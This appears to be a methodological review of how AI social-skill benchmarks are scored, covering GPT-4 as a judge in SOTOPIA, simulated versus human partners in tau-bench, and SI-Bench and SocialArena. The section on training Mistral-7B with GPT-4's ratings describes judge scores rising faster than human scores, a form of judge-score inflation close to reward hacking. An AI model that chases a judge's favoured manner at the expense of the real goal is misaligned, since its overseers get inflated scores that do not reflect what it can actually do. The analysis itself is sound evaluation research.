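### GPT-4 and human raters in 2023

Zhou and colleagues had people rate about 200 SOTOPIA episodes to find out whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. An appendix gives the number as 222, including 42 with at least one human player. Only 43 of 235 crowd workers passed the qualification test, and each episode had two raters from this group.

The raters' agreement was 0.503 on Randolph's kappa, which is 0 for random ratings and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues grouped the eleven possible scores into five bands before calculating it. Two random ratings would fall in the same band a fifth of the time, so kappa is (p − 0.2) / 0.8, where p is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same band. The raters therefore chose the same band about 60 per cent of the time.

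The second column below shows the result of this formula for each dimension. The other two columns show the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative terms.

| Dimension | Two people choose the same band | GPT-4 and people, model players | GPT-4 and people, human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 51% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 77% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
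| Relationship | 33% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 36% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 49% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 80% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | 96% | 0.22 | – |

The overall agreement of 0.503 comes largely from secrets and social rules. In most conversations nobody reveals a secret, so both raters give a 0. The correlation for secrets depends on the few conversations where someone does reveal one, which GPT-4 often judged much more leniently than people did. People often disagreed with each other on relationship and believability, which limits how well any judge could match them.

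A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are right, since a judge that added two points to every human score would correlate perfectly. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it tended to score higher. Llama-2's average believability score was 8.10 from GPT-4 and 4.28 from people, though the two averages come from different sets of conversations.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could substitute for human raters on some dimensions when it rated models, but only on goal completion when it rated people. Goal completion is the easiest dimension to judge because the judge knows the target, such as a price, and can find the final result in the transcript.

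GPT-4's ratings may agree better with human ratings for model players because models write more explicitly. People wrote about a third as many words per turn, so the judge had to infer more of what they meant. The gap could also be statistical. Some of the model players were weak and failed to stay in character, and it is easy to agree that they were less believable than GPT-4 as a player. If human players are all fairly believable, the judge has to detect much smaller differences. The study also had at most 84 human players, so the correlation of 0.27 for believability has a margin of error from about 0.06 to 0.46, which just includes the 0.45 for models. The drop for finances is harder to attribute to chance.

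### Scores after training on the judge's ratings

A judge that works tolerably well on ordinary models can become less accurate once a model has trained on its ratings. In SOTOPIA-π, the small model Mistral-7B learned from conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues then had both GPT-4 and people rate 28 conversations on hard tasks for each version of the model. These are the goal scores:

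| Player | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's best conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then on its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

The full training raised the goal score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but by only 1.40 in human ratings. GPT-4 also rated the model trained on GPT-4's conversations 0.61 points above GPT-3.5, while people rated it 0.53 points below. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores was 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 after the full training, although with 28 conversations that drop could be due to chance.

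This can happen even if the model never learns to exploit the judge. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus an unrelated error. Many of the conversations the judge scores highest will then be ones where the error was favourable. If the two scores correlate at r, on average only r² of a conversation's lead in the judge's scores also appears in the human scores, and the rest is error. When r is 0.76, error makes up 42 per cent of the lead. In the experiment, 43 per cent of the apparent gain was missing from the human ratings. The close match is partly luck, because much of the training material came from GPT-4 and not from Mistral, but it shows that ordinary judging errors are enough to explain the inflation.

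Most of the inflation appeared when Mistral copied GPT-4's conversations. Mistral may have picked up GPT-4's manner more easily than its skill at reaching goals, and the judge may have rewarded that manner.

The human scores also show less disagreement than the raters' original ratings. When two raters strongly disagreed, for example by more than five points on goal completion, Ruiyi Wang and colleagues discarded the ratings and collected new ones. They did this for about a fifth of the conversations.

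### Choosing between two replies

*Social Arena* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on comparisons. Its benchmark, SocialArena, ranks models by human votes on pairs of replies, and a 152-item subset, SocialArena-RewardBench, measures how well a judge reproduces expert verdicts. For each item, the judge reads a social scene and two replies, then answers that A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. It also has to give reasons, which count as correct if they are similar enough to the experts'.

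| Judge | Verdict matches the experts' | Items out of 152 | Reasons match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 83.6% | 127 | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 68 | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 68 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 67 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 65 | 25.0% |

A score of 44 per cent on 152 items has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 152), or about 4 points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 36 to 52 per cent. The four models' scores are therefore indistinguishable from one another, clearly worse than the human raters' and clearly better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four verdicts.

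Random guessing is too low a baseline, though. Across all of SocialArena's votes, 43.6 per cent favoured the reply labelled B and 39.2 per cent the one labelled A. If the 152 items have a similar mix, a judge that always answered "B" would also score about 44 per cent. The test therefore provides little evidence that the models can tell which reply is better. Their verdicts may still have some value, because answering "both good" when the correct answer is "A" is counted as just as wrong as answering "B".

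The human score of 84 per cent may be high partly because three experts had cross-checked these items, which probably removed some of the doubtful ones. In SocialArena's main data, all three annotators agreed on 39.2 per cent of the pairs and exactly two agreed on 52.5 per cent. Two annotators picked at random would therefore give the same verdict about 57 per cent of the time (39.2 + 52.5 / 3).

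The human raters had also studied worked examples and house rules. Under one rule, a compromise is unacceptable if it solves the problem now but makes the character look weak and leads to bad results later. Raters were also warned against sympathising with a character who has cheated or stolen. A judge that prefers the more conciliatory reply would often break these rules, and so might reasonable people who hadn't read them. This could explain part of the gap in reasons. The scoring could too, because a sound reason gets no credit if the experts didn't mention it.

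### Poor verdicts, good rankings

A judge that is unreliable on single conversations can still rank models well, because random errors mostly cancel out when they are averaged. If its scores for single conversations are typically off by three points in either direction, its average over 450 conversations will typically be off by 3 / √450, or about 0.14 points. On SOTOPIA, GPT-4 as judge and the human raters ranked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 in the same order for goal completion and believability.

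*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found the same contrast in a larger study of general chatbot replies. Five judges each compared 4,000 pairs of replies, and their median agreement with human votes on single pairs was low (kappa 0.217). Yet two of the judges ranked the nine chatbots almost as people did, reversing only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots. Two others reversed six, and the fifth reversed 15, close to a random order. Averaging therefore helps, but a single judge may still rank the chatbots poorly.

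Averaging over more conversations can't remove a judge's consistent bias towards one model, such as GPT-4's overrating of the trained Mistral by a point. Length is a likely source of such errors. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared ratings from 151 people with those of three model judges. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings of needless elaboration had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were largely measuring length, while people apparently distinguished long answers from padded ones.

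### Reducing judge error

More detailed instructions don't necessarily make a model a better judge. When Zhou and colleagues described each range of the scale, such as what a relationship score between −5 and −3 means, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's stayed at 0.71 for goals and fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability.

Splitting the judgement into concrete yes-or-no criteria looks more promising. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with a human on 96 per cent of 941 such decisions about software agents. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7 per cent agreement for a phone assistant that has to respect its user's preferences. These tasks have much clearer criteria than a tactful conversation. A rubric for Leo could cover whether Marta ends up knowing about Wednesday and whether he mentions her absence in front of others, but whether she felt embarrassed would remain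 a matter of opinion.

The closest evidence on social behaviour comes from *Sentipolis* (2026), which simulates characters with emotions. Linguists and model judges used the same rubric. Their agreement on believability was 0.73, where 1 is perfect, not far below the linguists' agreement with each other (0.81). The linguists agreed least about empathy (0.58), so even experts who share a rubric can still disagree.

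Researchers often use several judges as a safeguard, which can at least show whether a result depends on one of them. Minzheng Wang and colleagues rescored their SOTOPIA experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The scores changed, but their adaptive training method still beat the standard baseline. They caution that nobody had checked those two judges against human ratings on SOTOPIA.

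Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a bias, such as one towards long answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of all five judges reversed the order of four pairs of chatbots, twice as many as the best single judges did. A judge's consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that model judges repeated their own verdicts 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's built-in scoring in only 56.2 per cent of cases.

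*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to judge, agreed with six general-purpose judges at close to chance level. That test concerned how agents use software tools, and disagreeing with other models doesn't prove that Prometheus-2 was wrong. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a specialised judge will work well on a new kind of task.

Part of a model's score can come from checkable outcomes, which don't need a judge. *SocialGym* (2026) has models play social games whose rules determine who did better. A model judge using SOTOPIA's seven dimensions gave the higher score to the more successful player in 92.5 per cent of pairs, and its average scores ranked ten models almost exactly as the game results did. But the judge could read the result in the transcript, so this agreement mostly shows that it can tell who won. The game results also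 don't measure how a player won. Deception within a game didn't count as breaking a social rule, and nearly every model got a perfect score on the social rules dimension.

Whichever method researchers choose, they need human ratings to check it, and correlation alone is too lenient a check. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges correlated strongly with people, but only 27 also agreed with them on individual items about as well as people agreed with each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, collected about five human ratings for each of 900 replies. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human rating better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32). Those raters were crowd workers, whereas SocialArena's were trained, so a model judge can look better or worse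 than a human rater depending on which humans it is compared with.

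## Simulated partners compared with real people

Unlike a model judge, which scores a conversation after it ends, a simulated partner affects what is said in it. If the partner behaves as no person would, even perfect human raters will be scoring a conversation that would not have happened with a real person.

### How the partner changes the score

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a SOTOPIA seller who wants at least $3,400 for a BMW. If the buyer opens with a high offer, the seller can exploit that eagerness by asking for more. If the buyer opens very low, the seller has to defend the price or threaten to walk away. Because the result depends partly on how far the buyer will move, a poor negotiator could get full marks and a good one could fail.

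One study had four models play one another in every combination and found that weak models lowered their partners' overall scores, though it didn't measure yielding and stubborn buyers separately. In one episode, two characters try to find out whether they have a friend in common, which neither can do alone. Llama-2 kept replying without saying whether it knew any of GPT-4's friends, even after GPT-4 wrote, "I noticed you didn't answer my question". Both players failed the task, although only Llama-2 had stopped cooperating.

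The partner can even change which of two models scores higher. In Minzheng Wang and colleagues' SOTOPIA tests, untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored about a point higher than untrained Llama 3.1 8B when each talked with a copy of itself, but about a point lower when each talked with GPT-4o. Pairing each model with its own copy is an especially poor way to compare models, because each then has a different partner.

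A cleaner test changes only the partner. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model acts as a customer service agent and another plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shopping tasks and tried four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Repeated runs with the same customer varied by a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the tasks.

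### One author for both characters

In some social simulations, a single model writes every character's lines and knows what each character wants. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how much this matters by running SOTOPIA's scenarios in three ways. In the script version, one model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote all the lines. In the agent version, two copies of the model took turns, and each knew only its own character's goal and secret. A third version also used two copies, but let each see the other's private information.

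GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each produced 450 conversations per version. These are their average goal scores out of 10, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two agents who see each other's information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing a script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Giving each agent the other character's information closed nearly all of the gap between agents and script for Mixtral. It closed only a third of the gap for GPT-3.5, so most of the script's advantage there probably came from having one author decide what both characters would do.

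In the mutual-friend task, a scripted conversation can use information that the speakers wouldn't have. Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party, each with a list of five friends and instructions not to simply read out the names. Only Jacob is on both lists. In the scripted version, Donovan makes some small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. A real person in Donovan's place, unable to see Benjamin's list, would pick the right name first only one time in five. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13 per cent of the way through the scripts and 39 per cent of the way through the agents' conversations.

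In bargaining tasks, 94 per cent of the scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30 per cent of the agents' conversations. Agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely, which can be sensible when the buyer's and seller's targets don't overlap. The study included no human conversations, so neither figure shows what people would do.

Nine graduate students compared pairs of conversations and also found the scripts much more natural than the exchanges between agents with private information, probably in part because the agents were long-winded. This makes scripts appealing as training data, so Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of them, written for 269 new scenarios, and then tested it as an agent with private information.

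The training taught the model the style of the scripts. Its turns shortened to about 15 words, and the students no longer clearly preferred the scripts (p = 0.07), though a smaller preference may remain. The model's average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, but the gain came from tasks such as bargaining, where the share of conversations ending in a deal rose to 93 per cent, apparently because the model had learned to agree rather than negotiate.

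The model barely improved on the mutual-friend task. It copied the scripts' pattern of naming one friend early, but lacked the information that made this work in the scripts. In one conversation it named Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knew.

SOTOPIA's scores come from separate agents, so they don't have this fault. Other published simulations may have it without readers knowing. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a widely cited simulation from 2023, to find out which method it used. Its first version generated conversations as scripts.

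### 451 people in the customer's place

A simulated partner with private information is more realistic but still differs from a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by replacing τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They gave 451 US residents the same written instructions as the simulator, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Together, the participants went through each of 165 shopping and airline tasks three times. Thirty-one models then played the same customers, and the agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

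The researchers summarised the comparison in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components with equal weight. Four of them concern the customer's behaviour, and each combines several simple measurements, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0 per cent of people's. Each pair of rates can be compared by dividing twice the lower rate by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100, so that equal rates score 100. The score is about 48 for politeness and about 7 for short turns.

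The outcome component compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The last component compares the survey ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards. The second column of figures is for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
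| Style | Length of turns, politeness, repetition, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information | How much the customer gives away, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
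| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

The human score is below 100 because it comes from comparing the three groups of participants with one another. Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek and people, and outcomes account for only 4 per cent.

Replacing the equal weights with others could change which simulator looks best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet talked unlike a person and had an index of only 60.3, but it matched the human figure of 91.9 on outcomes, meaning it gave the agent about the right chance of success. It might therefore be better than DeepSeek for estimating how often an agent will succeed, but not for studying how agents handle rude customers.

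More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 72.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The 31 simulators tested don't include the leading models of late 2026.

### Why polite customers are easier

Two conversations about returning an air purifier show what the index measures. The human customer answers a request for name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", gives other details only when the agent asks, and at one point isn't sure which order it was. That conversation takes eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o plays the same customer. GPT-4o replies in full sentences, says without being asked that it has forgotten the order number, confirms exactly what it wants and thanks the agent.

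Simulated and human customers differ more when the agent makes a mistake. When an agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation, the human customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice and left the agent to fix it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help and suggested something the agent could do in the meantime. An agent with such a customer rarely has to draw out missing facts, calm anyone down or notice that a terse reply means something is wrong.

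GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' cooperative behaviour, which they call an "easy mode". The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying only politeness or patience. Their measure of reactions to errors also counts words such as "frustrated" anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

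The success rates also don't reliably match participants' judgements. A program compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one, and participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successes.

Seshadri and colleagues provide some independent support. Their simulated customers were polite in 39.2 per cent of turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for their human customers. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind, and blamed the customer alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people but 40 per cent of those with simulators. The human customers misread instructions or carried out only part of them. A benchmark with simulated customers therefore mostly exposes agents' errors in carrying out clear requests, and less often their trouble with unclear ones.

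The researchers also found that simulated customers predicted the agent's success better for some groups of people than for others. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, on which the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. Its average success rate in simulation was therefore 50 per cent. With white speakers of Standard American English, the average was 50.6 per cent. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was 39.4 per cent, so the simulation overestimated it by nearly 11 percentage points. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

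Even for the first group, the simulated and human success rates matched closely overall because errors cancelled out. At a typical level of difficulty, the rates differed by 11.7 points. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the true success rate on some of the "0 per cent" tasks was probably above zero.

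### From customer service to social tests

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* warns that its findings may not extend to open-ended social interaction. In τ-bench, the customer has a fixed request and no relationship with the agent to protect. The correct result is a database entry, whether or not the customer felt insulted.

In a test such as SOTOPIA, the score depends partly on how the partner feels. If the simulated Marta thanks Leo no matter how clumsily he tells her about the deadline, his relationship score will be too high even if he reaches his goal. Too much patience could therefore distort social scores more than it distorts τ-bench's success rates. But simulated partners aren't always too patient. In the 2024 study, the agents walked away from most sales. SOTOPIA's small human study is inconclusive. On the same 20 hard tasks, the model judge gave people slightly higher goal scores when their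 partners were human, but human raters gave them slightly higher goal scores when the partner was GPT-4.

The customer service findings about conversational style seem likely to apply to SOTOPIA as well. Language models tend to write long, polite, complete sentences, and SOTOPIA's GPT-4 players did too. The size of the effect on scores could be quite different, so the customer service results can't be used to correct SOTOPIA's scores.

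### Making simulators more lifelike

Telling simulators to behave more like people has had mixed results. In a 50-task test reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Politeness fell from 44 to 28 per cent of turns, closer to the human 11 per cent. But expressions of doubt rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and the model showed less emotion instead of more. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which brought simulated results closer to human ones for some of the groups that the simulator had matched worst.

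*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared prompting with retraining for simulating users in conversations with a search engine. A prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Prompts easily corrected the length. To test whether they also corrected other differences, the researchers trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it picks out the simulated message from a random pair of one real and one simulated message, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

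| Simulator | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best of four prompting methods | 0.84 |
| Small model trained on real users' messages | 0.45 |

Showing the model examples of real messages cut its average message length to 12.3 words, but a classifier still distinguished its messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.94. Training Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce real messages worked far better. That step alone lowered the AUC to 0.45. Further rounds of training, in which the model learned from its own most convincing messages, made little difference.

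Three people also read full dialogues and tried to pick out the human. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 with the trained one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the trained simulator from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers out of 30, and 4 is too far below that to be explained by chance. At least one reader could evidently tell the two apart but took the simulator for the human.

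The more lifelike messages also gave a more accurate picture of the search engine's performance. On one set of questions, the search engine found nothing relevant for 86 per cent of real users' messages. On those same turns, it found something relevant for 57 per cent of the default simulator's messages and 14 per cent of the trained simulator's. A simulator prompted to be terse still made the search engine look too good. The benchmark's organisers wrote the "real users'" messages themselves, so the trained simulator may have learned to write like an organiser.

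Models trained to imitate people did much worse on τ-bench than the best general models. One of them, UserLM, learned to write the human's side of a conversation from 384,000 human conversations, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its index was 62.0, and the other three specialised simulators scored 67.2, 59.8 and 46.9.

The two results are compatible because a search simulator only has to write a plausible next message, while a τ-bench customer has to carry out detailed instructions over many turns. These specialised models were small and followed instructions poorly, and UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A partner for SOTOPIA would be harder to train than a search simulator because it would need to sound like a person and also pursue a private goal for up to 20 turns. The nearest attempt may be DIAL, which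 Zerhoudi and colleagues describe as a simulator trained for mental-health support conversations. A classifier could barely tell its messages from real ones.

### The case for simulation

The best-supported argument for simulated partners is that they save people's time. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, playing every task once with each of the 31 simulators took over 5,000 conversations, while 451 people produced 495. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, testing one more agent on all 165 tasks, without repeating any, would take about 26 hours of people's time.

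Simulation is also repeatable, within limits. With the same model as the customer, Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.5 points over three runs. A researcher can restart a simulated conversation from any point, unlike one with a person. Repeating a simulation requires the model to remain available, however. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of τ-bench's original models, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

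The safety argument for simulated partners needs less evidence. A model that mishandles a simulated person in distress hurts nobody, so the first test of such conversations should use simulated partners. None of these studies measured that benefit. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the model is ready for real people, because failures that would harm them may not appear when the simulated partner is unusually patient.

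The most useful finding would be that simulated partners rank models correctly even when they behave unrealistically. Zerhoudi and colleagues' simulator ranked twelve search systems much as human assessors did. In two of three years, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.91, so about three of the 66 pairs of systems were ordered differently from the assessors' ranking. In the other year it was 0.66, or about eleven pairs. But the ranking came from the simulator's judgements of search results and held up without any simulated personality, so it is better evidence for using models as judges than as partners. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and writing help, is more relevant. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite its correlation of about 0.70 with human judgements for simulators that had user profiles.

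Neither customer service study can test the claim, because each had people talk to only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. SOTOPIA still needs this check. Its human participants talked only to GPT-4 and each other, so their conversations can't show whether the model that does best with simulated partners also does best with people.

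## Real conversations and human votes: SI-Bench and SocialArena

SI-Bench, from Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Hello Group, takes the partner's words from real conversations instead of simulating a partner. SocialArena, from a team led by researchers at Alibaba, uses invented scenes but pays people to compare the models' replies. Both benchmarks test a single reply, so neither can show how the other person would have reacted to it.

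### A difficult message and one reply

SI-Bench contains 2,221 conversations from a Chinese social networking app, with plenty of dialect and slang. Each conversation stops just after the other person sends a message that is hard to answer, and the model writes the user's reply. The models' instructions mention arranging to meet and exchanging contact details, so many of these conversations probably resemble dating chats.

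The difficult messages come in 12 kinds, which form four groups:

| Group | Kinds of message | Why a reply is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning | Euphemism, irony or sarcasm, humour, hint | The sender doesn't mean the words literally |
| Equivocation | Ambiguity, vagueness | The sender avoids taking a clear position |
| Relational distance | Rejection, sudden coolness after warmth | The sender is pulling away |
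| Relational test | Tests of worth, authenticity or commitment; answering a test with a counter-test | The sender wants proof of something, or challenges the user in return |

One annotator sorted each message and a second reviewed the choice. Huang and colleagues kept only the messages on which both fully agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but it probably removed many messages whose meaning was unclear, which are common in real chats. The researchers also removed identifying details and shortened long conversations, but kept at least six turns in each.

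In an invented example, two people have chatted every day for a week, and one of them writes, "I bet you say that to everyone." Before replying, the model fills in five fields. The first three concern the other person and the last two concern the model's own plan:

1. Motivation: she wants to know whether she matters more than his other contacts.
2. Cause: they met on an app where people talk to several others at once.
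3. Emotional attitude: she is interested but doubtful.
4. Social intention: reassure her and keep the conversation going.
5. Communicative strategy: tease her gently.

Three graduate students with backgrounds in psychology and linguistics scored the fields and the replies for 312 of the conversations. An analysis gets 0 if it is wrong, 5 if it is right but superficial, and 10 if it shows deep insight. A reply gets 0 if it is stiff, hurtful or evasive, 5 if it is fluent and safe but passive, and 10 if it also takes the lead in the conversation.

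### Better analysis, weaker replies

Huang and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology. In the table below, "reading" is the average of the three scores for understanding the other person, and "planning" is the average of the other two. The models also replied directly, without filling in the fields, and the last column shows how often the annotators preferred the reply that followed written reasoning.

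| Model | Reading | Planning | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Reasoned reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 33.2% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.47 | 5.06 | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |
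| Qwen2.5-Max | 5.8 | 7.5 | 4.47 | 4.85 | 39.0% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 33.1% |
| Human expert | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro explained motives much better than the expert but wrote weaker direct replies, though a second expert might have scored quite differently. On planning, Gemini was only barely ahead of the expert overall and was slightly behind on choosing a strategy (6.99 to 7.11).

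The expert may have read everyone correctly and still scored about 5.7 on motives, because a correct first impression earns only half marks. Someone who got every motive right but gave a deep analysis for only one conversation in seven would average about the same. The expert, a graduate student with 312 messages to explain, had good reason to be brief. The models wrote longer and more varied analyses, which the scale favours.

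The reply scale has a different bias, towards replies that steer the conversation. "I don't, I promise" would probably get a 5 for the invented message, because it only defends the sender. "Have coffee with me on Saturday and find out" could get a 10, because it steers the conversation towards a meeting. Yet a woman with real doubts might prefer the first reply and find the second pushy. The models were also instructed to influence or control the conversation in no more than 15 characters, which is one short sentence in Chinese. A high score therefore means skill at taking charge in a single line, which people may see as either charm or pressure.

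Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reply quality are largely decoupled, but their scores only partly support this. Across the eight models, the reading score and the direct-reply score have a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation is almost 0.8 without Doubao 1.5 Pro Character, which had the lowest reading score but a higher direct-reply score than three other models. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate.

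Models' reading scores were highest for messages with an explicit challenge, such as tests of worth or commitment, and lowest for euphemistic, ambiguous, sarcastic and vague messages.

### When written reasoning spoils a reply

For every model, the annotators preferred the direct reply to the reasoned one more than half the time. They preferred GPT-4o's reasoned replies 48.6 per cent of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance, but the other seven results are not. In one case where reasoning did harm, the other person was pressing for a call. The model wrote in its analysis that it should change the topic, then abruptly switched to something else. Its direct reply changed the topic more naturally, by turning the request for a call into light companionship.

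The average scores are less one-sided. Reasoning lowered them for five models but raised them for GPT-4o (by 0.53 points), Qwen2.5-Max (0.38) and Claude Opus 4 (0.04). A method can lose most comparisons and still raise the average if it loses narrowly and wins by a lot. Reasoning may have prevented some very bad replies from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max while making many of their ordinary ones a little stiffer.

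The expert's replies also got worse after the written analysis, from 6.40 to 6.13. Huang and colleagues suggest that the forced sequence of steps interfered with a person's intuition. If so, the form itself may be at fault. It required the reply to match the chosen technique, which encourages the same literal-mindedness that spoiled the reply about the call. Doubao 1.6 also reasons before it answers, so even its "direct" replies may have followed reasoning that nobody scored. The result is good evidence against this five-step form but much weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

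Huang and colleagues also removed one field at a time for four of the models. Without the strategy field, all four wrote worse replies. Without the motivation field, Doubao 1.5 Pro Character's score rose from 4.32 to 5.91, while Qwen2.5-Max's fell from 5.23 to 3.41. The paper describes samples of 100 conversations, but nearly all the published averages are multiples of 5/22, as they would be if each came from only 22 ratings. If so, differences of this size could easily be chance.

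### Invented scenes and paid raters

SocialArena has 5,702 scenes, compared with the 312 conversations that SI-Bench's annotators scored. Zongqi Wang and colleagues built the scenes by combining six features: whether a user takes part, whether the scene has two people or a group, how they are related, whether their interests conflict, what need drives them, and how formal the occasion is. These features give 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations, which a Qwen3 model turned into scenes using keywords from old books.

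In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised funding. Jamie stayed, and his department is being reorganised. Jamie mentions that he has worked three weekends in a row and was answering e-mails at two in the morning. The model plays Alex. It first writes Alex's private thoughts, sorted into categories such as emotions, beliefs and intentions, and then writes Alex's next line, so that raters can judge the thoughts and the line separately.

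Filters and human reviewers removed scenes involving serious illness, major crimes or betrayals, as well as trivial disagreements, such as colleagues debating where to order lunch. Both sides of a conflict had to have a reasonable case, and someone had to need an immediate answer. These rules produce scenes worth arguing about but exclude the small frictions that are common at work.

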